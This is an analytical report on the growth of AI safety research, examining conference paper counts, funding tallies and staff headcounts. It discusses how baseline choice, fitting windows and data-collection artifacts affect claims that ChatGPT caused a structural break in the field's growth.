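# Trend Continuation and Structural Breaks in the Growth of AI Safety

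## Growth series, trends and breaks

AI safety is research on keeping highly capable AI systems from doing serious harm, whether because people misuse them or because the systems act in ways their makers never intended. Three leading machine-learning conferences accepted 9 AI safety papers in 2019 and 744 in 2025. A steep rise like this is weak evidence that a particular event caused it, because a field can grow steeply for years without one. Writers often credit the rise to an event, such as OpenAI's release of ChatGPT in November 2022, and they may be right. The question is whether an event made AI safety grow faster or the field was already growing that fast.

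In *Whose Safety?*, Silva (2026) counted safety papers at ten conferences on machine learning, language processing and AI ethics, placed an "inflection" between 2023 and 2024, and noted that this fits accounts that date the institutional rise of AI safety to 2023. The review *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025) puts the start of increasing growth at 2016 and assumes that the spread of deep learning (training neural networks with many layers) was part of the cause. Both claims are cautious and both could be true, but they name different causes seven years apart, and both base the link between growth and cause on timing.

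### The conference count

A growth series is a count or sum recorded at regular intervals, such as papers per year or grant money per quarter. The series below covers the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) and the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS). The safety share is the percentage of all papers accepted at the conferences counted that are safety papers.

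| Year | Accepted papers | Safety papers | Safety share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 2,701 | 9 | 0.33% |
| 2020 | 3,669 | 26 | 0.71% |
| 2021 | 4,674 | 31 | 0.66% |
| 2022 | 4,998 | 48 | 0.96% |
| 2023 | 6,619 | 101 | 1.53% |
| 2024 | 8,905 | 370 | 4.15% |
| 2025 | 12,249 | 744 | 6.07% |
| 2026 (ICLR and ICML only) | 11,979 | 999 | 8.34% |

The compilers used a large language model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, to sort all 55,794 papers by title and abstract into four classes: AI safety; truthfulness, reliability and explainability; ethics and fairness; and general capabilities. Safety here means work on frontier systems and misalignment, so a paper on the robustness of an ordinary image classifier normally falls outside it. The count also leaves out workshop papers, preprints, reports and blog posts, where much safety research appears, so it measures how far safety has entered mainstream machine learning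 rather than the size of the field.

Silva's shares are similar, at 1.5% in 2023, 4.0% in 2024 and 6.4% in 2025. The agreement is only somewhat reassuring, because Silva's ten conferences include the same three and Silva also used DeepSeek models to classify papers from titles and abstracts.

The last row is incomplete because NeurIPS 2026 has not taken place yet. It runs from 6 to 13 December in Sydney, Atlanta and Paris, according to the October newsletter from NeurIPS (2026). This leaves a large gap, since NeurIPS's *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025) reports 5,290 accepted papers in the 2025 main track, about 43% of that year's total in the table.

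Safety papers at ICLR and ICML more than doubled in a year, from an estimated 420 in 2025 to 999 in 2026. The 2025 estimate applies a safety share of 6.07% to the roughly 7,000 papers the two conferences accepted. Much of the increase comes from the growth of the conferences themselves, which accepted about 70% more papers in 2026. The full 2025 count of 744 includes NeurIPS and the 2026 count does not, so comparing them directly shows a gain of only 34%, which could be mistaken for a sharp slowdown.

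The safety share avoids both problems, because dividing by accepted papers removes the growth of the conferences and makes a year with two conferences roughly comparable to a year with three. In Silva's data, the number of safety papers at the ten conferences rose 38-fold between 2020 and 2025, while their share rose 13-fold. The remaining factor of about three comes from the conferences getting bigger. Using the share for an incomplete year assumes that the missing conference has a similar share to the others. The three have had similar shares so far, so 8.34% is probably a decent estimate for the whole of 2026, but it could change once the NeurIPS papers are in.

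### Constant percentage growth

The simplest model of a growing field assumes the same percentage growth every year. In *Growth rates of modern science*, Bornmann, Haunschild and Mutz (2020) give the example of 100 publications growing at 10% a year. They become 110 after one year and 121 after two, because the second 10% applies to the larger number. The paper traces the idea to Derek de Solla Price, the pioneer of measuring science, who wrote that "the bigger a thing is, the faster it grows". It estimates that science as a whole grows by 4.10% a year, doubling every 17.3 years.

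Growth at such a pace looks modest on a chart. Suppose an invented field publishes 10 papers in year 0 and grows by exactly 40% every year, with no events affecting it. The table gives its output and the height of each point on two charts, both ten centimetres tall. The first has an ordinary scale that starts at zero. The second has a log scale, on which equal distances represent equal ratios, so the step from 10 to 20 is as long as the step from 100 to 200.

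| Year | Papers | Height, ordinary scale | Height, log scale (axis starts at 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0.3 cm | 0 cm |
| 2 | 20 | 0.7 cm | 2 cm |
| 4 | 38 | 1.3 cm | 4 cm |
| 6 | 75 | 2.6 cm | 6 cm |
| 8 | 148 | 5.1 cm | 8 cm |
| 10 | 289 | 10 cm | 10 cm |

On an ordinary scale, a field growing 40% a year looks almost flat for five or six years and then seems to take off around year 7, even though its growth rate hasn't changed. The apparent take-off also moves with the end of the chart. At 40% a year the field doubles in just over two years, so the top half of the chart always covers roughly the last two years of data. If the series ends at year 5, the take-off seems to come in year 3, and if it ends at year 10, in year 8. On a log scale, constant percentage growth is a straight line, and a real change in the growth rate appears as a bend.

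A log scale magnifies noise in small numbers. Three extra safety papers in 2019 would have moved that year's point on a log chart as far as 333 extra papers would move the 2026 point. The 2021 dip in the safety share is an example of this noise, since three more safety papers would have turned it into a rise.

### The equation

A straight line on the log scale has a simple equation:

ln *y* = *a* + *bt*

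Here *y* is the value of the series, *t* is the time in years, and ln is the natural logarithm. The intercept *a* is the logarithm of the starting value, and *b* is the slope. Each year, *y* grows by a factor of e^*b* (e is about 2.718), so the yearly growth rate is e^*b* − 1 and the doubling time is ln 2 / *b*. For the invented field, *b* is 0.336.

*The Evolution of Phytochemical and Medicinal Plant Research in Chile* fits a log-linear trend to counts of articles published between 1976 and 2025. The slope is 0.1085, which gives a growth rate of e^0.1085 − 1, or about 11.46% a year, and a doubling time of 6.4 years.

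The slope of a logarithmic trend is close to the percentage growth rate only when growth is slow. A slope of 0.1085 means growth of 11.46%, so reading it as 10.85% is a small error. The error is large at the speeds found in AI safety. Between 2023 and 2024 the safety share rose from 1.53% to 4.15%, a difference of 1.00 in logarithms, which is growth of 172% rather than 100%.

The safety share cannot keep growing at a constant percentage rate, because it cannot exceed 100%. At 40% annual growth from 8.34%, it would pass that limit in under eight years. Price expected something similar of science in general, with exponential growth slowly flattening into an S-shape as people and money run short. A slowdown alone would therefore not be a sign that some event had hurt the field.

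### Baselines and breaks

Crediting growth to an event means comparing what happened with a baseline, the path the series is assumed to have followed without the event. In *Comparison of six statistical methods for interrupted time series studies*, Turner, Karahalios and colleagues (2021) describe how public health researchers usually estimate a baseline when they evaluate new laws or hospital policies. They fit a trend to the data from before the event, extend it past the event, and measure the gap between the extended trend and the real figures. Turner and colleagues note that the trend has to be modelled correctly, which is hard to check because nobody can observe the baseline. For the conference table, the choice of baseline changes the answer considerably.

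A structural break is a lasting change in the level or growth rate of a series, as opposed to ordinary scatter around its trend. It can be a level shift, in which the series jumps once and then grows at its earlier rate, or a slope change, in which the growth rate changes. Suppose a field publishes 100 papers in year 0, its output grows 40% a year, and an event occurs just after the year 2 count. In the second row below, the event doubles output once. In the third row, it raises yearly growth from 40% to 80%.

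| Year | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 100 | 140 | 196 | 274 | 384 | 538 | 753 |
| Level shift | 100 | 140 | 196 | 549 | 768 | 1,076 | 1,506 |
| Slope change | 100 | 140 | 196 | 353 | 635 | 1,143 | 2,058 |

After the level shift, the field stays twice as large as it would have been, while after the slope change its lead over the baseline grows every year. Yet in year 5, three years after the event, the two series are within about 6% of each other, too close to tell apart from that year's total alone. The annual growth rates differ clearly, at 180%, 40% and 40% after the level shift and 80% in all three years after the slope change. If output instead rose to 549 in year 3 and returned to the baseline of 384 in year 4, that would be a spike rather than a break, because the increase did not last. With data ending in year 3, nobody could distinguish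 a spike from a level shift.

Turner and colleagues write both kinds of break into one equation. Applied to the logarithm of a growth series, it reads:

ln *y* = β₀ + β₁*t* + β₂*D* + β₃(*t* − *T*)*D* + ε

The first two terms give the original straight line. *T* is the time of the event, and *D* equals 0 before the event and 1 after it. β₂ is the size of the level shift, β₃ is the change in slope, and ε is the scatter that the line leaves unexplained. In the invented example, the level shift has β₂ = 0.693 (the logarithm of 2) and β₃ = 0, and the slope change has β₂ = 0 and β₃ = 0.251. An analyst can also drop either the level-shift term or the slope-change term from the start. *Effect size quantification for interrupted time series analysis* ties that decision to the effect the analyst expects the event to have, which is a reason to decide before looking at the data.

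A single line can fit a series well even if the series contains a break. The Chilean study reports that its line accounts for 95% of the variation in the data, and an earlier paper on world science, also titled *Growth rates of modern science* (2014), reports 96% for its exponential curve. But a single straight line fitted to the logarithms of the level-shift row above accounts for 97% of the variation, even though that series doubled abruptly. Most of the variation in any steeply growing series comes from its trend, so almost any rising line will fit it well.

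### Event dates, break dates and lags

The event date is when something happened that might have changed the series. The break date is when the series itself appears to change, as estimated from the data. Analysts can start from either date. Bornmann and colleagues started from the data, using a statistical procedure to divide the history of scientific publishing into segments with different growth rates. They found that five segments fitted best, and afterwards related them to episodes such as industrialisation and the Second World War. An analyst can also start from an event, such as the release of ChatGPT, and ask whether the series of papers changed.

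The response lag is the time between an event and its effect on the series. For conference papers, the calendar fixes much of this lag. NeurIPS's *Call For Papers 2026* set 6 May as the deadline for full papers and 24 September for decisions, and the conference opens on 6 December, seven months after the deadline. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. On a calendar like the 2026 one, a researcher who changed direction the next day would have had about five months to produce a NeurIPS paper, which would have entered the count for 2023. Few people move that fast, and a new doctoral student or grant programme would take longer to affect the count, so a lag of one to two years seems reasonable.

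That fits a bend between 2023 and 2024 well, but it also fits many other things. An analyst who sees the series change in 2024 and allows any lag from zero to two years can attribute the change to any event from 2022 to 2024.

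## Choosing the baseline

A baseline built on less data depends more on its assumptions. *Interrupted time series regression for the evaluation of public health interventions* (Lopez Bernal, Cummins and Gasparrini, 2016) uses the example of Italy's ban on smoking in public places, which began in January 2005. The data cover 59 months of hospital admissions for acute heart trouble, 36 of them before the ban, with 600 to 1,100 cases a month. Admissions after the ban were about 11% below the baseline. With that much data, a few miscounted cases would hardly change the baseline.

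The conference table has only four yearly points from before the release of ChatGPT, and the earliest is based on nine papers, so the assumptions behind the baseline matter far more than they would with more data. *Creating effective interrupted time series graphs* recommends drawing the baseline as a dashed line to show that it extends the earlier trend and contains no observations. For AI safety, that line could go in several quite different places, depending on the assumptions.

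### What each baseline assumes

The simplest baseline is no growth. *Methodological Considerations for Use of Routine Health Information System Data*, a guide to evaluating malaria programmes, points out that a plain before-and-after comparison assumes this, because it credits the programme with any change. That assumption is plainly wrong for a count of papers in a growing field. The three conferences accepted 48 safety papers in 2022 and 744 in 2025, but few people would say the number would have stayed at 48 without ChatGPT.

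Another baseline assumes that safety papers grow at the same rate as AI research as a whole. If safety had kept its 2022 share of accepted papers, the 2025 conferences would have had about 118 safety papers. The actual number is 6.3 times that, and 15.5 times the number expected with no growth. Under this baseline the safety share stays constant, so plotting the share instead of the count means choosing this baseline. Whether AI research is a fair comparison for safety research is a separate question about causes.

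A straight-line baseline adds the same amount each year. *Open Philanthropy's AI grants*, a 2022 analysis, used one to project the AI grants of Open Philanthropy, the field's largest philanthropic funder, from its seven yearly totals for 2015 to 2021. The fitted line rose by about $9 million a year and explained 42% of the variation. Its p-value was 0.11, meaning that a series with no trend would produce a slope this steep about one time in nine. The line reached $105 million in 2025, while users of the forecasting site Metaculus expected $70 million.

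Both figures were far too low. The funder renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025, and its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports commitments of $351 million in 2025 and more than $1 billion expected in 2026. The *ai safety funder bulletin* puts 2025 at about $400 million. The 2022 analysis covered every grant in the funder's programme on risks from advanced AI, while the $351 million covers technical safety, security and fieldbuilding, but this difference probably doesn't explain a threefold gap.

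An analyst who used that straight line as the baseline would find an enormous break after 2021. There may have been one, but spending that grows by a steady percentage eventually rises above any straight line, even without a break.

Constant percentage growth is the usual choice for a young field. Because it cannot last, an S-curve is the obvious alternative. *Sigmoids behaving badly* (2021) gives the equation of the most common S-curve, the logistic curve:

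*y*′ = *k*(1 − *y*/*L*)*y*

Here *y*′ is how fast *y* is growing, *k* is the early growth rate and *L* is the ceiling. While *y* is small compared with *L*, the bracket is close to 1 and the curve is almost exponential. As *y* approaches *L*, the bracket shrinks towards zero and growth stops.

Early data contain almost no information about the ceiling. Suppose two logistic curves are fitted to the safety share for 2019 to 2022, one with a ceiling of 5% and the other with a ceiling of 100%. They never differ by more than about 0.01 percentage points in those four years, so no analyst could have chosen between them in 2022. For 2026 they predict shares of 2.5% and 3.4%, respectively. The share passed 5% in 2025, so either a 5% ceiling was wrong from the start or something raised the ceiling.

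The remaining option is a random-growth baseline, which draws each year's growth rate from a distribution and applies it to the previous year's level. Its central forecast is similar to that of constant percentage growth, but its range of plausible outcomes is much wider.

The next table applies these baselines to the safety share. These original calculations use only data from 2019 to 2022, because the conferences had chosen all their 2022 papers before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The actual share in 2026 is 8.34%.

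| Baseline | Assumption | Predicted share in 2026 | Actual ÷ predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| No growth in the share | Stays at the 2022 value | 0.96% | 8.7 |
| Straight line | Adds 0.18 percentage points a year | 1.7% | 5.0 |
| S-curve | Early growth slows towards a ceiling of 10% | 2.9% | 2.9 |
| Constant percentage growth | Grows 36% a year | 3.4% | 2.4 |
| Random growth, central forecast | Grows from the 2022 value at the average rate since 2019 | 3.9% | 2.1 |

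The actual share is above all five predictions, so growth since 2022 has been faster than in any of these simple continuations. How much faster depends mostly on the choice of baseline. Using the same eight rows of data, someone could report that the safety share is twice what it would have been without ChatGPT, or almost nine times, depending on how large they wanted the effect to look.

Constant percentage growth seems the most reasonable of the simple options. The share was below 1% in 2022, so a ceiling had little influence. New safety researchers also tend to be students or colleagues of existing ones, so the field grows roughly in proportion to its size. This still leaves open which years to fit.

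### The fitting window

The 3.4% in the table comes from an ordinary least-squares fit, which picks the line with the smallest total of squared errors. The logarithms of the safety share (in per cent) for 2019 to 2022 are −1.099, −0.344, −0.411 and −0.040. Their average is −0.474, which is the height of the line at the midpoint of the window, halfway between 2020 and 2021. To get the slope, multiply each logarithm by its distance in years from the midpoint (−1.5, −0.5, 0.5 and 1.5), add the results, and divide by the sum of the squared distances:

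*b* = 1.555 / 5 = 0.311

The slope of 0.311 means growth of e^0.311 − 1, or about 36% a year. Since 2026 is 5.5 years after the midpoint, the line predicts a logarithm of −0.474 + 5.5 × 0.311 = 1.237, which is a share of 3.4%.

Changing the window by a single year at either end changes the answer a lot.

| Years fitted | Growth a year | Predicted share in 2026 | Actual ÷ predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
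| 2019–2022 | 36% | 3.4% | 2.4 |
| 2020–2022 | 16% | 1.6% | 5.1 |
| 2019–2023 | 40% | 4.0% | 2.1 |
| 2020–2023 | 31% | 3.0% | 2.8 |

The excess is between two and five times, depending mostly on whether the window starts in 2019 or 2020. The share doubled between those years and then hardly moved until 2022, so a window that starts in 2020 misses the early rise.

That early rise rests on the nine safety papers of 2019, and small changes in that number have large effects on the prediction for 2026:

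| Safety papers in 2019 | Growth a year, 2019–2022 | Predicted share in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 54% | 6.1% |
| 9 (actual) | 36% | 3.4% |
| 12 | 25% | 2.3% |

The 2019 count could easily have been three papers higher or lower if the classifier had treated borderline papers differently or reviewers had made slightly different decisions. With six papers in 2019, the actual share for 2026 would be only 1.4 times the baseline, and with twelve it would be 3.6 times. The 2019 point has this much influence because it lies at one end of a short line that is extended a long way. The 2022 point, at the other end, has even more influence, but it is based on 48 papers, so it is less likely to be badly off.

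One remedy is to give small counts less weight. Lopez Bernal and colleagues used Poisson regression for the heart data, which allows a count of nine to vary much more, relative to its size, than a count of 900. They also adjusted for population size, and the number of accepted papers can serve the same purpose here. Applied to the conference table for 2019 to 2022, Poisson regression gives growth of 31% a year and a prediction of 2.8% for 2026. Without 2019, it gives 19% and 1.8%. The two windows still give different results, though the gap is smaller than with ordinary least squares, and the excess now ranges from three to four and a half times.

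Lopez Bernal and colleagues warn that a longer history can also mislead if the trend changed along the way, because the old years no longer describe the path the series was on. Safety research may have changed in this way between 2019 and 2022. In 2019 there were almost no large language models to study, and a handful of people wrote most of the papers. If it did change, 2019 should be left out, and the excess is about five. But an analyst could equally argue that the flat stretch from 2020 to 2021 was a blip and that including 2019 helps correct for it.

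The end of the window has the same problem. Including 2023 is sensible if ChatGPT took more than a year to affect conference papers. If it acted faster, the baseline includes part of the effect it is meant to help measure. This is one reason the windows ending in 2023 give higher predictions for 2026.

The window can even change what kind of break appears. The next table extends two of the fitted lines year by year.

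| Year | Actual share | Line fitted to 2019–2022 | Actual ÷ line | Line fitted to 2020–2022 | Actual ÷ line |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 1.53% | 1.36% | 1.1 | 1.04% | 1.5 |
| 2024 | 4.15% | 1.85% | 2.2 | 1.21% | 3.4 |
| 2025 | 6.07% | 2.52% | 2.4 | 1.41% | 4.3 |
| 2026 | 8.34% | 3.44% | 2.4 | 1.64% | 5.1 |

If the baseline includes 2019, the share jumps in 2024 and then grows at about its old rate, which is a level shift. Without 2019, the gap between the share and the baseline widens every year, which looks like a slope change. A one-off jump might come from conferences becoming more willing to accept safety papers, or from existing language-model researchers moving into safety all at once, while a lasting rise in the growth rate suggests that the field is recruiting faster. The data after 2022 are the same either way, so the interpretation depends on whether the baseline includes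 the nine papers from 2019.

The same thing happens in published work with much better data. *Political instability and child anemia in Peru* uses yearly figures from 2006 to 2024 and dates the interruption to 2017. Its baseline extends the plateau that began in 2011. By 2024 the modelled rate of anaemia was 1.4 percentage points below that baseline. Moving the interruption by one year turned this improvement into a deterioration, with the rate 0.4 points above the baseline for 2016 and 1.4 points above for 2018. The study reports all three results, and an analysis of the safety share should likewise report its excess as a range over windows.

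For the safety share, at least the direction of the result is the same for every window, with the actual figure well above the line. The share seems to have departed from steady growth, but it is less clear that steady growth is the right comparison.

### Random growth

A fitted trend line assumes both an average growth rate and that departures from the line are temporary. After a good year, the series should tend to move back toward the line the next year. Utrecht University's *Deterministic versus stochastic trends* describes this kind of trend as a direct function of time. The textbook chapter *Stochastic and deterministic trends* adds that such a trend implicitly assumes its slope will never change.

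The random-growth baseline drops both assumptions. On the log scale it is:

ln *y*(*t*) = ln *y*(*t* − 1) + μ + ε(*t*)

In a random walk with drift, this year's value equals last year's value plus average growth μ and a random shock ε. A good year raises the starting point for every year that follows, and the series doesn't tend to return to a fixed trend. This seems closer to how a research field works. If a new funder pays for twenty doctoral students in one year, they are still in the field the next year, and some of them go on to supervise students of their own.

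The choice matters because deterministic and stochastic trends can give the same average growth but very different estimates of how surprising a departure is. *Stochastic and deterministic trends* fits both to the number of visitors to Australia. Both give growth of about 0.17 million people a year, but the stochastic trend, a random walk, has much wider forecast ranges because its errors accumulate.

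For the safety share, the yearly changes in the logarithm are:

| Year | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log change | 0.75 | −0.07 | 0.37 | 0.46 | 1.00 | 0.38 | 0.32 |

Excluding 2024, the six changes average 0.37, with a standard deviation (the typical distance from the average) of 0.26. The 2024 change is 0.63 above that average, or 2.4 standard deviations. This is unusual but far from impossible, especially since six values give only a rough estimate of the spread and 2024 was chosen for examination because its change is the largest of the seven.

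The excess looks even more ordinary over a longer period. Random shocks partly cancel, so the standard deviation of their sum grows with the square root of the number of years. Over the four years from 2022 to 2026 it is 0.26 × √4, or about 0.53. The logarithm of the share rose by 2.16 in that time, against an expected 4 × 0.37 = 1.48. The difference of 0.68 means the share is about twice its expected level, but this is only 1.3 standard deviations. If growth in AI safety varies this much from year to year, the rise since 2022 needs no special explanation.

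But growth probably doesn't vary this much. Apart from 2024, the extreme values in the table are 0.75 and −0.07, and they come from the years with the fewest papers. The changes in 2022, 2023, 2025 and 2026, when counts were larger, all lie between 0.32 and 0.46. If each year's count scattered around its true level as Poisson regression assumes, counting noise alone would give the six changes a standard deviation of about 0.24, close to the observed 0.26. Nearly all the apparent variation in growth could therefore be noise, and the underlying growth rate might have been almost constant.

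Counting noise doesn't accumulate from year to year. An accidental shortage of safety papers in 2019 makes 2020 look like a boom, but it doesn't affect the number of papers in 2026. The calculation over four years therefore treats too much of the scatter as lasting and understates how unusual the recent rise was. By 2024 the counts were large enough that counting noise added only about 0.11 to the yearly change, and the 2024 excess of 0.63 is more than five times that.

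The jump in 2024 is therefore very unlikely to be chance variation from small numbers. It could still be a large random shock of the kind a growing field occasionally has. Seven changes are too few to show how often such shocks occur. A longer record of the field, or records from similar fields, would help much more than a more sophisticated model.

The later years can't settle the question either. After 2024 the share kept growing, at 46% and then 37% a year, with no sign of falling back towards its old trend line. This rules out a temporary spike, but it fits both a level shift caused by an event and a random-growth series that had one very good year, because both predict that the gain will last. They differ only in whether the good year had a particular cause, which can't be determined from the share alone.

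Formal tests can also fail to distinguish a single break from a slope that keeps changing. In *Lectures on Structural Change*, Zivot (2003) simulated 200 observations of a relationship whose slope wandered randomly from one observation to the next, with no single break. A standard test for a break at the midpoint returned a value of 80, where anything above about 3 counts as significant. The slope had indeed not stayed constant, but an analyst who took the result as evidence of one event at the midpoint would have been wrong.

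### Did governance funding explode after ChatGPT?

The popular claim that grants for AI governance (work on the laws, standards and institutions that should control AI) exploded after the release of ChatGPT also depends on the choice of baseline. One tally of these grants follows, with no figure for 2019.

| Year | Governance grants | Compared with the previous figure |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | $0.4 million | |
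| 2020 | $1.5 million | 3.8 times, over two years |
| 2021 | $3.6 million | 2.4 times |
| 2022 | $10.3 million | 2.9 times |
| 2023 | $18.4 million | 1.8 times |

The total rose 46-fold in five years. It had already risen 26-fold by the end of 2022, and funders had made nearly all of that year's grants before ChatGPT came out at the end of November. The largest increase in dollars, $8.1 million, came in 2023, so that year stands out on a chart with a linear scale. But percentage growth was lower in 2023 than in either of the two previous years.

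The baselines for governance funding in 2023 disagree. Assuming no growth predicts $10.3 million, and a straight line fitted to the four earlier figures predicts $10.1 million. Actual funding was $18.4 million, about 1.8 times either prediction. Constant percentage growth, fitted to the logarithms of the same four figures, gives a rate of 123% a year and predicts $19.6 million, slightly more than the actual amount.

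So the claim is wrong if it means that governance funding began to take off or grow faster after ChatGPT. On these figures, it was already more than doubling every year.

ChatGPT may still have mattered a good deal. Growth of 123% a year can't last long, since it would put governance grants at about $5 billion a year by 2030. Some slowdown was due, and it might have been sharper without ChatGPT. A slowdown was also likely in 2023 specifically, because the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in the same month that ChatGPT came out, along with its charitable fund, which had given money to AI safety in 2022. If the loss of that money would otherwise have held funding at $10 million, then an increase to $18 million is a large effect. The figures also end in 2023, and a foundation that changed its priorities in response to ChatGPT might well have needed a year or more to find organisations to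 fund.

The early totals include so few grants that adding or removing one can reverse the pattern. Open Philanthropy's *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology* records a $55 million grant in January 2019 to launch CSET, a think tank that advises the US government on AI and security. CSET received two more grants in 2021, of $8 million and $38.9 million. The tally's total for 2021 is $3.6 million, so it must exclude both.

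CSET's work is AI policy by most definitions, and Open Philanthropy classifies it under risks from advanced AI. If the three grants count as governance funding in the years they were awarded, the total was at least $55 million in 2019 and about $50 million in 2021, both far above 2023. Spreading the large grants evenly over the five and three years they were meant to cover is fairer. It gives about $34 million for 2022 and $42 million for 2023, an increase of 24%, though some people describe the growth as an explosion.

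## Changes in the record that look like changes in the field

Whoever compiles a growth series decides what to count, where to look for it and which year to assign it to. These decisions can create a bend in the series when the field didn't change, or hide a real one, much as leaving out three CSET grants reversed the pattern in the governance totals. Statistical tests don't help because they only analyze the compiled numbers, so an analyst has to find out how the compiler made these decisions.

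### Present staff in past years

A headcount compiled in September 2025 put the AI safety field at about 1,100 full-time equivalents, with about 600 in technical research and 500 in non-technical work such as policy and advocacy. The compiler listed organisations, estimated the safety staff of each from team pages, LinkedIn and published output, and fitted curves to the yearly totals for 2010 to 2025. An exponential curve fitted technical work best, with growth of 24% a year in organisations and 21% in staff. A straight line fitted non-technical work well, and the compiler summarised it as growth of about 30% a year, although a straight line has no constant percentage rate.

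The same compiler had estimated 400 people in 2022, 300 of them technical. Growth from 400 to 1,100 in three years is (1,100 / 400)^(1/3) − 1, or 40% a year. That is almost twice the fitted 21%, but the 21% covers only technical staff. Between the two estimates, technical staff grew by 26% a year, modestly above their fitted rate, and non-technical staff grew by 71% a year, far above theirs.

The fitted rates are low partly because the compiler knew only how many people each organisation employed in 2025, and assigned that number to every year since its founding. Google DeepMind was founded in 2010 and has 30 people on the list, so the series includes 30 safety researchers there that year. The total for 2015 was about 50. A reader who remembered the field in 2015 guessed that it had at most 30 people, and the compiler agreed that 50 was too high.

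For the 2022 headcount, the compiler instead assumed that each organisation grew in a straight line from its founding to its present size. The table applies both assumptions to the published 2025 list of technical organisations, with straight-line growth starting from one person. The calculations are this report's own and omit the smaller of two entries for an organisation the compiler listed twice by mistake.

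| Year | Present staff in every year | Straight-line growth from one person |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 108 | 34 |
| 2020 | 154 | 80 |
| 2022 | 396 | 158 |
| 2023 | 532 | 248 |
| 2025 | 614 | 614 |
| Growth a year, 2022–2025 | 16% | 57% |

The same list of organisations gives growth of 16% or 57% a year, depending on an assumption about years that nobody measured. The compiler's estimate in 2022 was 300, about midway between the two columns, so the true figure is probably between them.

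Counting an organisation's present staff in every year since its founding can also hide a break completely. If the release of ChatGPT had led every existing organisation to double its staff in 2023, the series would contain the doubled staff in every year back to each founding, with no change in 2023. Such a series changes only when an organisation is founded or closes.

Counting an organization's present staff in every year since its founding can also exaggerate a break. The compiler described slow growth until about 2020 and rapid growth afterwards. Any exponential curve looks like that on an ordinary scale, but this series also bends on a log scale. With present staff counted in every year, growth rises from 9% a year in 2016–2020 to 51% in 2020–2023. If staff numbers are instead assumed to grow in a straight line, it rises from 24% to 46%. Growth may well have accelerated, but the first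 method makes the acceleration look much sharper. For example, Anthropic was founded in 2021 and has 40 people on the list, so it accounts for 40 of the 110 researchers added to the series that year, long before it had hired most of them.

The 40% figure has a different weakness, because the compiler's list grew along with the field. The 2025 version includes more organisations, some founded before 2022. Organisations that already existed in 2022 account for 294 of the 489 non-technical staff on the 2025 list, while the 2022 estimate for the whole non-technical field was 100. Some of these organisations did hire, but the compiler also counted staff more generously. The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence in Cambridge went from 4 people in the revised 2022 headcount to 25 in 2025, though one of its staff commented that perhaps a quarter of the 25, or about 6, worked on governing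 transformative AI.

So 21% is probably too low for technical staff and 40% is probably too high for the whole field. Neither figure is good enough to test for a break in 2022 or 2023.

### The last points of a series

The curve for technical staff flattens in 2025, and one reader thought it looked more like an S-curve than an exponential. The compiler replied that it was only September, so the list did not yet include every organisation that would start that year.

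The missing months explain some of the flattening but probably not all of it. The list has 15 technical organisations founded in 2024 and 5 in 2025. Scaling the 5 from nine months to twelve gives about 7. The compiler may also have missed some very new organisations, since a group of three people often has no team page in its first few months.

The staffing assumption flattens the curve further. Organisations founded from 2021 to 2023 have an average of 11 people on the list, while those founded in 2024 and 2025 have 5, presumably because they have had less time to hire. The series counts the older organisations at their mature size from the start, but the newer ones only at their early size. Growth would therefore seem to slow at the end even if people kept founding organisations and hiring at the same pace, though the S-curve could still be real.

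Another reader noticed that the compiler's estimates for past years had risen between the two headcounts. The estimate for 2016 rose from fewer than 50 technical researchers in the 2022 version to more than 100 in the 2025 version. The reader suggested that the field in 2025 might be 50–100% larger than the headcount, because the latest total is always too low if compilers keep discovering people who had already been working for years. The compiler attributed the higher past estimates partly to the longer list and partly to the new staffing assumption. The table above supports the second explanation, because straight-line growth gives only 34 researchers in 2016, even with the longer list.

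Missing recent data can make a growing field appear to shrink. *Understanding AI alignment research* (2022) collected alignment research from sources that included 707 manuscripts on the preprint server arXiv. The number of arXiv papers in the collection unexpectedly fell after 2020. Many of them had come from existing reading lists, most of which had been written in 2020 or earlier and never updated. After a wider search of arXiv, the decline became an increase.

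The error was not visible in the declining numbers themselves. The decline surprised the compilers, so they checked it, and they found the error because they knew how they had gathered the papers. They might never have checked a false increase, because everyone expected growth.

If a compiler uses old reading lists for the years up to 2020 and a broad search for later years, the series will jump between 2020 and 2021. It is safer to run the broad search over every year, including those the reading lists covered well.

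### Uneven collection and changing searches

The tally of governance grants comes from a database of 323 events in the history of AI safety, from 2005 to June 2026. The database contains 9 events for 2005 to 2013 and 82 for 2024 to mid-2026, even without counting grants and other funding. Its compiler warns that this difference partly reflects the effort put into researching each period. The compiler relied mostly on retrospectives for the early years, but went through original documents in several passes for the recent ones.

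The database lists 24 organisations founded in 2024, a record, and 7 founded in 2025. Its compiler took new organisations from a growth analysis, apparently the September 2025 headcount, which also lists exactly 7 founded in 2025. If that was the source, the drop is mostly due to the headcount being done before the year ended, and the match between the two datasets is not independent evidence of a slowdown.

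The compiler also counted arXiv papers by keyword, and over time widened the searches from exact phrases to lists of synonyms, and from titles alone to titles and abstracts. The compiler concluded that much of the apparent jump in individual topics came from the wider searches. Conversely, removing the word "interpretability" from the search for interpretability research (the study of what happens inside a model) cut the count severalfold, because the word had matched a large part of ordinary machine learning.

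The compiler ran one combined search over all years to get a figure for the whole field, counting each paper once. The table shows the result next to the safety papers from the three conferences.

| Year | arXiv safety papers | Growth | Conference safety papers | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 351 | | 31 | |
| 2022 | 427 | 22% | 48 | 55% |
| 2023 | 890 | 108% | 101 | 110% |
| 2024 | 2,191 | 146% | 370 | 266% |
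| 2025 | 3,813 | 74% | 744 | 101% |

The two series come from different methods, a keyword search and a language-model classifier, but both grew fastest in 2024 and slowed in 2025. The arXiv series also sped up sharply in 2023, which makes sense if preprints appear months before the conference versions. The agreement between the two series is fairly good evidence that the rise after 2022 is not an artifact of the conference classifier.

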